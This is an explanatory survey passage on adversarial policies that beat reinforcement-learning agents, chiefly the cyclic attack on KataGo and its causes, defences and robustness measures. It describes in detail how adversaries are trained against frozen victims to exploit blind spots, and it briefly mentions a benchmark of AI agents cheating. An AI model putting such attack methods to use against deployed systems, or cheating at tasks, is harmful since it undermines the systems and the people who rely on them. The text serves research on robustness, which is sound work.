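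However, these experiments don't show that the features are useful for playing the games. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on the altered pictures to show that the changes carried useful information, and Korkmaz has no equivalent test. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that image changes chosen without reference to the agent's policy can harm performance about as much as changes designed against it. Some of the shared sensitivity may therefore reflect how these networks process unusual images in general. Korkmaz also edited the agents' inputs directly, so the results don't show that another player could produce the same effect by moving.

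### From shortcuts to adversarial failure

The clearest example of a link between a shortcut and a harmful opponent is still the Pong agent, which relied on its opponent's paddle and failed against the lazy opponent. Researchers identified that cue and designed an opponent that made it unreliable. They have also trained an adversary that makes the runner fail, but they have not identified a cue that explains the failure.

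An attack may not require the victim to rely on shortcuts. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) traces adversarial policies to self-play, which often ends short of an equilibrium and so leaves weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock too often is exploitable even if it relies on no misleading features. Gleave told Filan that when his group continued training a normal opponent against the victim, the opponent didn't improve, although an adversary trained from scratch could win. The two players had apparently reached a point where small changes no longer helped, and training put no pressure on either to fix a weakness that the other wasn't exploiting. This explains how a weakness can survive self-play, but not why a particular pose makes the runner fall.

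An experiment like the buzzsaw edit in CoinRun could help answer that. Researchers would look for a direction in the runner's activations that responds strongly to the adversary's pose, remove it, and test the runner against both blockers. If the runner stopped losing to the adversary but did worse against the normal blocker, it had probably relied on a useful feature that the adversary could manipulate. If it stopped losing to the adversary and played the normal blocker as well as before, the weakness was more likely a leftover sensitivity like that of Lim and Soh's robots.

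## Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

People don't play You Shall Not Pass, so they can't easily judge how good its runner was before it was attacked. Its falls might only mean that training had left it mediocre. Go allows a better test, because a program beat one of the world's best players in 2016 and people know the game well enough to recognise a terrible move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a 2022 preprint presented at a conference in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their best adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but a novice can beat that adversary.

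### The rules that matter

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a **group**, and the empty points next to a group are its **liberties**. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two connected stones have six. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board.

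A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once, and a stone placed in either would have no liberties. Players call a group "dead" if it can't avoid capture, even while its stones are still on the board.

A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones enclose. In these experiments White also got 6.5 points for moving second, which rules out draws.

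When two people finish a game, they usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo's matches used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a rule set for computer Go that has no such step. This version removes stones only from territory so secure that its owner could pass on every turn and still keep it. Any other stone left on the board counts as alive, so a player who is ahead may need to capture dead stones before it is safe to pass.

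### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's network, like the CoinRun agent's, has a policy output and a value output. KataGo's value output estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then checks these outputs with a tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Each position examined counts as one **visit**.

On each visit, the search starts from the current board and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet. At KataGo's own turns it follows the move c with the highest

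Q(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

Here Q(c) is the average estimated chance of winning over the positions already examined after move c, and n(c) is the number of those positions. P(c) is the probability from the policy output, N is the total of n(c) over all the moves, and α is a constant. At the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. Suppose that α = 1 and the search has already examined 100 positions:

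| Move | Q | P | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.60 |

The search examines B next. C looks equally good so far, but it comes later because the policy output gives it a low probability. If C is the only winning move, a short search may miss it.

When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most. With a single visit, it effectively does no search and plays directly from the policy output. It learns by self-play, training the policy output to match the results of its searches and the value output to predict the winner.

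Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at the level of a top-100 European player without search, and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move. With 512 visits, its estimated Elo rating is about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human player at the time. A lead of 655 Elo points predicts a win in about 98% of games. The estimates are rough because they rely on a chain of matches between programs, but the gap is large.

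KataGo should be harder to push into a mistake than a humanoid, which can lose because a slightly wrong movement topples it. KataGo chooses from a fixed set of moves and can check each one by search. Self-play should also have exposed any weakness that is easy to find. Wang and colleagues also cite an argument that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so that cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors mostly disappear among strong players.

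### Training against a frozen Go program

As in the attack on the runner, the researchers froze the victim's network, here KataGo's, and trained an adversary against it. The adversary could only place stones or pass. Its training program could run KataGo's network on any board position but couldn't read its weights.

The adversary used KataGo's training method with a few changes. It learned only from its own moves, rather than from both sides' moves as in self-play, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

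The adversary's tree search also had to model its opponent differently, because ordinary search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way the program itself does. At KataGo's turns in the search tree, the adversary sampled a move from KataGo's own policy output. This predicts KataGo accurately when it plays without search but underestimates its strength when it searches. A more faithful version runs KataGo's full search at each of those turns, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, one move could require about 2.5 million evaluations.

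The adversary's network started from random weights and would have lost every game to the latest KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against weaker, publicly available networks from earlier in KataGo's training. They moved to a stronger network whenever the adversary won more than half its games, and later they also increased KataGo's visits. The adversary could learn something even from defeats because its network also had to predict outcomes such as which player would end up owning each point.

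The finished adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in KataGo's, and evaluating a position with it took about a fiftieth of the computation.

### An early pass

The first adversary trained only against versions of KataGo that didn't search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the latest of these versions, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

This adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo dominates. Most human players would consider those stones dead and the game lost for the adversary. KataGo apparently evaluates the position the same way, and it passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary gets points for its corner, while its scattered stones keep KataGo from scoring much of the area around them.

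In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its final move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and its predicted margin of victory averaged 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that the adversary wins only because of an unusual way of scoring, and that KataGo would win if the players removed dead stones before scoring, as people do. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules, received them as an input, and had its optional settings for human-style passing switched off. KataGo therefore made a real mistake under the rules it was playing by, but the mistake was about when to stop playing and is little evidence of how well KataGo understands the fighting on the board.

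Even a brief search by KataGo mostly prevents the attack. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. The win rate recovered to 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's search accurately, but when KataGo used 16 visits, even that version won only 8% of games.

The researchers also added a hard-coded rule that forbids KataGo from passing until its only legal moves are inside its own completely secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. However, the rule created a new weakness in positions called seki, where each player has a group next to the same empty points and whoever plays there first loses their stones. The right choice is to pass, which the rule doesn't allow. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up these positions and beat the protected version, though it lost to the ordinary one.

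### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on KataGo with the passing rule in place. This time the adversary played a series of opponents, from a small early network without search to the latest network with 131,072 visits. It learned the **cyclic attack**, in which it gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then captures the ring.

Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo but less than 2% as many games, because each game against an opponent that searches deeply takes a lot of computation. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training computation, won 94% of its games against the protected KataGo at 4,096 visits. The table gives the results for the strongest version, which used 600 visits per move throughout.

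| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Off | 50 | 72% |

The adversary had trained only against the protected version, so its wins with the rule off show that it wasn't exploiting a side effect of the rule.

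These results also put a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, two perfect players would average 0. An opponent that wins 97.3% of its games averages 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. The maximum is 1, so KataGo at 4,096 visits is almost as exploitable as a player can be.

### One game, move by move

The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the passing rule on.

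The adversary opened with odd, weak moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at more than 90%. A strong human player would also have been happy with Black's position.

At move 20 the adversary started building a small square group in one quarter of the board. This group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere the adversary mostly played near the edges, leaving the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helps later, because KataGo rates its position there as strong enough to ignore several of the adversary's moves.

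KataGo's stones surrounded the dead group and connected on the far side, forming a ring. At move 74 the adversary began using its dead stones to help enclose the ring from outside. This took more than 100 moves, and KataGo did little to stop it.

At move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move. KataGo played elsewhere, after which the ring could not escape. The game went on for another 109 moves without changing the outcome.

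In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until very late, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimate changes more slowly and is less extreme.

Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in all of them KataGo had formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring, either at once or a move later, but played elsewhere. In some cases it seems to have predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend, because it modeled KataGo as playing without search. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, though usually with moves it might have played anyway to finish a won game.

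About 40% of the way through training, before it learned the cyclic attack, the adversary won by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, whether or not they formed rings. This worked against the latest network without search but almost never when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The adversary later focused on rings, but it did not learn to carry out the attack early enough to beat KataGo with search until near the end of training.

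### How much more thinking helps

With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake, but it can still lose with a feasible amount. It lost even at ten million visits, when it was examining almost 17,000 times as many positions per move as its opponent. At that setting, a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more. The drop from 97.3% to 72% is too large to be chance, but with 50 games at each setting, the difference between 82% and 72% could be. KataGo also split its largest searches across up to 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to make a search of a given size less effective. It might have done somewhat better with a single-threaded search of ten million visits.

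The adversary's win rate could also fall with more search only because KataGo forms fewer rings. To test directly how well KataGo evaluates positions, Pelrine took ten games it had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits to find a winning move.

| Visits | Positions where KataGo ranked a winning move first |
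|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search clearly improves KataGo's play in these positions, but the adversary can respond by setting traps that take more moves to play out. In 25 wins by the earlier version of the adversary, KataGo made its losing mistake an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 wins by the finished adversary against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4. KataGo has to look further ahead to avoid these longer traps, and the number of possible continuations grows quickly with each extra move.

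The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary did best with between 128 and 600 search visits, and more search made no difference or slightly weakened it. Its advantage seems to come from predicting what KataGo will overlook, and deeper search doesn't improve that prediction.

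### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues tested whether the weakness was specific to KataGo by running the adversary, without further training, against two other programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Both programs searched tens of thousands of positions per move and probably play better than any human at those settings.

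The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's. In a comment on the explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang pointed out that a player who beat the world's top-rated human in 3.5% of games would rank in the top 250. A novice-level player should win essentially none. The low win rates are therefore good evidence of a shared weakness, but they don't show how often an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would win.

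People can also carry out the attack. Pelrine, whom the explainer describes as a very strong amateur well short of professional level, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. On KGS, an online Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, a customised KataGo. According to the project's *Human games* page, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

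Pelrine won after giving this program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players have since used the attack against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

His method has three stages. The player first builds a small group inside the program's area and lets the program surround it. The player then surrounds the resulting ring, and finally secures the capture before the program reacts. The player also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. This requires real skill at Go, but not an exact sequence of moves or a particular position. The attack therefore differs from most adversarial images, which people can't construct by hand.

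The cyclic adversary is itself a poor Go player. Tony Wang, who describes himself as a weak amateur, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both games. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public on KGS and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

In these games the adversary predicted its human opponents' moves by treating the opponents as KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much, since the adversary did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

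### Related attacks on Go programs

DeepMind researchers had independently developed a similar attack to measure exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022, *Approximate Exploitability*). It also used the frozen opponent's policy during the search. They first tested it against simple opponents, where the best possible result was known or easy to estimate. Against opponents that moved at random, it usually achieved at least 95% of that result.

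Their main target in Go was a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo builds on. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of games against the copy when it played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. It is less clear whether this copy was superhuman. It had never played a human or KataGo, and Wang and colleagues' indirect estimates of its strength range from around the top 300 human players to slightly better than Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to a Go program in 2016. The attack on KataGo avoids this doubt because it works at settings where KataGo plays far above human level.

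Lan and colleagues changed the board instead of training an opponent. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that made no real difference, and checked whether a program then made an obvious mistake. They counted a stone as meaningless if adding it, compared with a pass, changed the chance of winning by no more than 0.1, as estimated by KataGo with 800 visits.

Each game offered about 600,000 altered boards on average, too many to examine one by one. Suppose an attack must make the program's estimate wrong by at least 0.5. The examiner's estimates for the original and altered boards can differ by at most 0.1, so the program's estimate for the altered board must differ from the examiner's estimate for the original by at least 0.4. Checking this first ruled out more than 99% of the altered boards without another slow examination.

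When four Go programs played without search, the two-stone attacks found a serious error in 92% to 100% of games. Lan and colleagues also gave KataGo 50 visits and tested it on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had played against itself. The attacks still made KataGo badly misjudge who was winning in 58% of the games and choose a losing move in 68%. In one example, KataGo saved four black stones and gave up the chance to kill a large white group.

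Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the altered boards and could quickly confirm for 90% of them that the added stones were meaningless. They recognised every bad move by the networks playing without search, but only 70% of the bad moves by programs that searched, whose mistakes were subtler.

Many of these attacks worked because the networks relied too heavily on the most recent move, which is part of their input. In the example above, KataGo's network chose correctly when its input marked a relevant white stone as the last one played. Averaging its policy over two different orders of moves cut the success rate of one-stone attacks from 84% to 58%. In ordinary games, the last move is often a good clue to where the next one should go, so this reliance looks like the kind of shortcut that made Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle.

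An opponent can't use these altered boards directly, because no player can add stones for both sides in the middle of a game. Wang and colleagues note that the altered history also makes it look as if KataGo had just chosen a pointless move. An attacker who could force such a move could force a worse one instead. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to steer a program into these positions. The cyclic adversary does steer its opponent into vulnerable positions, using legal moves from an empty board.

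### What "superhuman" means after this

Elo ratings can't consistently rank KataGo, the adversary and human players. The adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo, which implies a rating about 620 points higher than KataGo's. That would put it above 5,100, well over 1,000 points higher than the best human, yet it loses to people near the bottom of the human scale. The argument that strong Go players form a nearly transitive ranking may still hold for players who try to play well, but it doesn't cover an opponent trained to exploit one of them.

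The explainer concluded from the human wins that Go programs are probably not superhuman. One commenter replied that people were using a strategy that a computer had found, at a substantial fraction of the cost of training KataGo. The explainer's author compared this to a chess player who uses a computer to prepare for a match and still gets the credit for winning. Both points are reasonable, but they address different questions. Pelrine did beat KataGo, but people had been playing it and studying its moves since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this weakness before.

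KataGo is superhuman when judged by its results against people who play ordinary Go. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) still calls such programs superhuman and describes how human players have improved by learning from them. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, uses KataGo as the opponent in its Go tasks. But a program that beats people at ordinary Go can still have weaknesses a person could exploit. KataGo's developer has since added ring positions to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a new cyclic adversary that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

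## Why Go programs misjudge circular groups

When KataGo loses to the cyclic attack, it is usually more than 99% sure of winning until shortly before the capture. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* measures the error in these estimates with the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability KataGo gave to the actual result. A 50% estimate scores 0.69 whoever wins, while a 99% estimate of winning scores 4.6 if the program is defeated. In games the adversary won, KataGo's cross-entropy loss stayed above its usual self-play level until about 40 or 50 moves before the end. In one game, its estimate swung up and down between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a defeat.

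Search relies on the same network, so it doesn't catch the mistake sooner. If the network rates the ring as safe in every position the search examines, the average of those ratings is wrong too. The search can correct the error only once it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

The error may come from how the network adds up information about a long group. Another possible explanation is that self-play gave KataGo very few chances to correct the error.

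### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. In each convolutional layer, a point on the board receives information only from the points next to it. To count a long group's liberties, the network would have to pass partial counts from stone to stone over many layers.

Suppose a ring of 16 black stones surrounds a small white group and has only two liberties left, both on the outside. At each step, every stone takes the count from its neighbour on one side, adds any liberty of its own, and passes the total to its neighbour on the other side. This happens in both directions round the ring, and a stone's estimate of the group's liberties is its own plus the two counts it receives.

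If a white stone replaces one of the 16 black stones, the rest form a chain with two ends. Each count starts at an end, so it includes every liberty once and then stops growing. A closed ring has no ends, so the counts keep going around it. The table gives the estimate at a stone that touches neither liberty.

| Steps | Ring with a gap | Closed ring |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 32 | 2 | 8 |
| 48 | 2 | 12 |

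A group with two liberties is in serious danger, while one with twelve looks safe. A real network has different weights in every layer and wouldn't follow this rule exactly, so the numbers show only the direction of the error.

To count correctly, the network would also need to track which stones it had already included, which takes more of its capacity. Wu guesses that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, so training does little to reward this tracking. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and compact enough for a few layers to recognise. If he is right, the running total is a kind of spurious feature, because it matches the true number of liberties in almost every training game but an opponent can create a position where it doesn't.

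Besides local operations, KataGo's network uses global pooling, which summarises each channel over the whole board. But this summary doesn't show which liberties belong to which group, so pooling alone wouldn't solve the problem.

### Breaking the ring with one stone

If the ring itself causes the error, breaking it should remove the error even when nothing else important changes. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of nearly identical boards. They closed or opened a ring by changing the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or by moving a stone one space. They chose changes that barely affected the score, the safety of the groups or the best next move, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

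They then compared the network's activations on the two boards, layer by layer. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board, and no earlier layer showed a comparable pattern. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the original network with a later one, trained on ring positions, on the same board. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe, and it disappeared in a control pair where the ring was already broken on both boards.

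These channels clearly respond to whether a ring is closed, but the mistake may begin earlier in the network. The network trained on ring positions started to diverge from the original at about layer 11, and the gap widened at around layers 16 and 21. Wang and colleagues accept that layer 26 may only be where the problem shows up most strongly.

The comparison also doesn't show what the channels represent. They could hold an inflated liberty count, a general judgement that the group is safe, or something else that differs between the boards. Researchers could test the counting hypothesis more directly by training a probe to read the number of liberties from each layer. If the hypothesis is right, the probe's count for a closed ring should be too high and grow with each layer. Researchers could also copy the layer 26 channels from the broken-ring board to the closed-ring board and check whether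 the estimate improves, much as the CoinRun researchers edited the buzzsaw feature.

### Weaknesses that programmers fixed by hand

Go programs had trouble with long patterns before anyone trained the cyclic adversary. One example is the ladder, a chase that beginners learn early, in which the defender has only one way to escape at each turn and the attacker only one way to continue. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge or another stone, which decides who wins. The result can therefore depend on a single stone dozens of moves away, and programs often misjudge ladders even when they search thousands of positions per move.

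KataGo avoids most of these mistakes because separate, ordinary code works out ladders and gives the results to the network as input. Other code supplies liberty counts, because programs sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to lose its last liberty.

A network could miscount liberties even though it receives them as input, because each of the 22 inputs for a point on the board is a yes-or-no flag. Such flags can easily mark a group that is nearly out of liberties, but they are less suited to giving the full total for a long ring. This might also explain why KataGo's estimate collapses so late, if the flags mark the danger only when the ring is almost captured. That is a guess, which Wang and colleagues didn't test.

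The network seems to judge large groups poorly in general, since most of the large groups that the adversary captured earlier in its training were not rings. A closed ring makes the error so big that even a deep search does not correct it.

Handwritten inputs help only with weaknesses that programmers already know about. Wang and colleagues didn't know that Go programs misjudge circular groups until their adversary exposed this.

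### A Go player without convolution

The cyclic attack also works against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other programs, which suggests a shared cause. That cause could be their convolutional networks or their training, since these programs resemble KataGo in both. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues separated the two by training a Go program by self-play with a vision transformer in place of the convolutional layers.

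A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, here two points by two, and in every layer each patch can receive information directly from any other, so counts no longer have to pass from neighbour to neighbour. If that restriction alone caused the error, the new program should judge circular groups correctly.

The program had 16 layers and learned only from its own games. With 65,536 visits per move, its estimated Elo rating was 3,974, slightly above the highest rating any human had reached. It won two of three games against professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, it lost the other after falling behind in a complicated opening pattern called the flying dagger. KataGo once had the same weakness, which its developer fixed by adding positions from that opening to the training data. The new program trained without those positions. One game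 is little evidence, but it suggests that a transformer can share a weakness with convolutional programs when it trains in the same way.

The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, though a player at its beginner level should have won none. After Tseng and colleagues trained it further against the transformer, it won 78% of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by capturing a circular group.

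A slightly deeper network would probably not have avoided the problem. The transformer's 16 layers may be too few to analyse a group that stretches across a full-sized board, but this should matter less on a smaller board, and the adversary still beat the transformer on 13 by 13 boards. Tseng and colleagues also built a ring position on an 11 by 11 board that the transformer misjudged with 512 visits.

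A small convolutional program trained in the same way as the transformer served as a control. It also lost to the adversary that had learned to beat the transformer, so the adversary wasn't exploiting a peculiarity of transformers.

The experiment shows that convolution is not necessary for the vulnerability, but it may still contribute. The convolutional control became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer, so transformers may be slightly more robust at a given level of skill. Wu's counting hypothesis could also be right in a broader form. A transformer can pass information across the board in one step, but it doesn't have to, and it may learn the same simple rule if that rule works in nearly all of its games. The two kinds of program also had the same inputs and output layers. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would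 solve the problem.

### What self-play cannot reveal

With convolution no longer a sufficient explanation, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that trains only against copies of itself can have a serious weakness that its results never show. The size of such a weakness is the policy's exploitability:

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

Here π is the policy under test, σ is any policy the opponent might choose, and u(σ, π) is the opponent's average result. The value of the game, v, is the opponent's average result if both players played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0 if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1.

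If a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, the best reply is to play paper every time. This gains an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. But the player averages 0 against a copy of itself, as does every policy in this game, whether its exploitability is 0 or 1. An even record in self-play therefore doesn't show how exploitable a policy is.

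Training can still shift the player toward paper, which does slightly better than the alternatives. If the new policy is 30% rock, 40% paper and 30% scissors, it beats the old one by an average of 0.01 per game. But it is still just as exploitable as the old one, because an opponent who always plays scissors gains an average of 0.1 per game against it. More steps of this kind can take the player from paper to scissors and back to rock.

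Some idealized forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium if each player can find the best reply among all possible policies. But a Go program improves through small changes to its network and tries only a tiny share of possible strategies.

Self-play can also converge without correcting an error, because the opponent makes the same error. If both copies of KataGo rate a ring as safe, the one that could attack it doesn't try to surround it, which would take dozens of moves. The ring's owner usually wins, and training on that result reinforces the estimate that such rings are safe.

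Suppose a large ring in danger appears in one game in a thousand, and the opponent surrounds it correctly in one such game in a hundred. The mistake then decides one game in 100,000. Turning a win into a loss changes the result by 2, so the mistake lowers the program's average result in self-play by 0.00002 per game. The cyclic adversary, which tries to create the same situation in every game, averages 0.946 against KataGo. Training can easily come close to the best possible result without correcting such a mistake, just as it left agents pursuing the wrong goal when few mazes had the cheese in an unusual place.

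More self-play may even make a program easier to attack. In both the transformer and the convolutional control, vulnerability to the adversary appeared early in training and showed no sign of falling as the programs got stronger. Pelrine's observation of an early version of KataGo may help explain this. The adversary's attack on large groups was less effective against that version than against stronger ones, apparently because the weaker program kept making unnecessary defensive moves. It seemed not to detect the trap, but the extra moves often saved the group anyway. A stronger program learns not to waste moves on groups it evaluates as safe, so it is more exposed when that evaluation is wrong.

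### A loop of three players

There was good reason to expect less of this in Go than in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues report an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that Go becomes more transitive as players improve. If the argument is right, self-play might go in circles early in training and still end with a policy that is hard to exploit.

The argument gives no obvious reason to expect that an amateur would beat the adversary, the adversary would beat KataGo, and KataGo would beat the amateur. Each of these results is lopsided, so luck between players of similar strength can't explain this cycle.

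The loop doesn't strictly refute a claim about skilled players, because KataGo is the only highly skilled player in it. But a program's exploitability depends on whichever opponent does best against it, even if that opponent would lose to almost everyone else. Self-play stops providing weak opponents once the program has improved past them, and it never provided one with a very specialized skill.

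Researchers have proposed training against a varied population of opponents. Depending on how the training creates that variety, some of these opponents might attack circular groups.

### Networks that learned from human games

If self-play were the whole explanation, a network trained on human games should judge rings well. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong amateurs. One was convolutional. The other alternated convolutional blocks, intended to handle local fighting, with transformer blocks, intended to connect distant parts of the board.

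In a test on 24 games that the cyclic adversary had won against KataGo, each network predicted who would own the ring's points at the end, from −1 for White to +1 for Black. A completely wrong prediction for a point has a squared error of 4, and a prediction of 0, meaning undecided, has an error of 1. The convolutional network's average error was 2.58, so it was usually wrong with some confidence. The hybrid's was 1.07, which is much better but about the same as predicting 0 every time.

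The networks also played the adversary from openings taken from these games, with a ring already on the board. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network in 70.44% of 720 games, and against the hybrid in 23.91%. The hybrid also did better on ladders. A small added output, trained on top of each frozen network, predicted whether a ladder would succeed. On a test set in which half the cases were escapes, its accuracy was 80.01% for the hybrid and 59.15% for the convolutional network.

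Network design therefore makes a difference, as Wu's hypothesis would suggest. But the convolutional network had never trained by self-play and still misjudged rings, which suggests that self-play isn't necessary for the error either. Ju and colleagues don't draw this conclusion themselves. The results are hard to compare directly, because the attacks and starting positions differed:

| Network | Learned from | Adversary trained against it? | Share of games lost |
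|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Self-play | Yes | 78% |
| Convolutional | Human games | No | 70% |
| Hybrid | Human games | No | 24% |

The hybrid's result in the last row is the most encouraging, but the adversary was trained to beat KataGo and never practised against the hybrid. The pure transformer also looked fairly safe until an adversary was trained specifically against it. Its loss rate then rose from 2.5% to 78%, even though it used 128 times as many visits in the second test. The hybrid might do just as badly against an adversary trained to beat it.

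The failing programs all trained on too few games in which someone loses a large ring. Such games are rare between strong human players and between copies of the same program. With so few exceptions in the data, both kinds of network may learn a rule that works for ordinary groups, and the network's design then affects how badly that rule fails on a ring. Self-play makes the problem worse because the opponent has the same weakness and doesn't attack it.

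This account fits the evidence better than blaming either convolution or self-play alone, but a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. After about a year and a half of training that included ring positions, KataGo still lost to a new adversary that captured rings of a slightly different shape.

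## Defences against adversarial opponents

KataGo's training on ring positions protected it against the original cyclic adversary but not against newly trained ones. Robustness to a known attack therefore does not guarantee robustness to an attacker who trains a new adversary against the defended agent. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that nearly all proposed defences target a specific attack, which leaves the attacker free to design another.

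### Three measures of robustness

Researchers can test an image classifier's robustness by limiting how much an attacker may change each pixel and counting the errors. Go has no similar limit because an opponent may play any legal move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes three other measures of robustness.

**Human robustness** compares a program's worst mistakes with what an ordinary player would do. A program is not human-robust if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at moments in a game chosen by an all-knowing observer, would consistently and intentionally do much better. KataGo fails this test because an amateur who took over in time would capture the small group inside the ring. The improvement must be intentional so that lucky habits, such as a beginner's tendency to capture stones that are already dead, don't count.

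**Training-compute robustness** is the least computation that an attacker needs to train a successful adversary. For a victim π and a target win rate q, it is

R(π, q) = min { cost of training σ : σ wins at least a share q of its games against π }

where the adversary σ may use no more computation per move than π. Tseng and colleagues measure the cost in GPU-days, each a day's work by one V100 graphics processor. The original cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. R(KataGo, 0.97) is therefore at most 2,223 GPU-days, or 10% of the 21,681 that KataGo's own training took. (The earlier figure of 14% used a lower estimate of KataGo's training cost.) A better training method might find an equally strong attack for less, so a successful attack only sets an upper limit on this kind of robustness.

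**Inference-compute robustness** is how quickly a victim's results improve as it searches more. The baseline is its improvement against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the victim needs more extra search to overcome the adversary than to overcome the copy, search is an inefficient defence. This was true of every defended program in the study when it faced its strongest adversary.

### Retraining the runner

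The simplest defence is to train the victim further against the adversary that beat it. Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner in You Shall Not Pass, and the adversarial blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a runner trained only against this blocker forgot how to play against a normal one. Training against both blockers largely prevented this, although the normal blocker still won somewhat more often than before.

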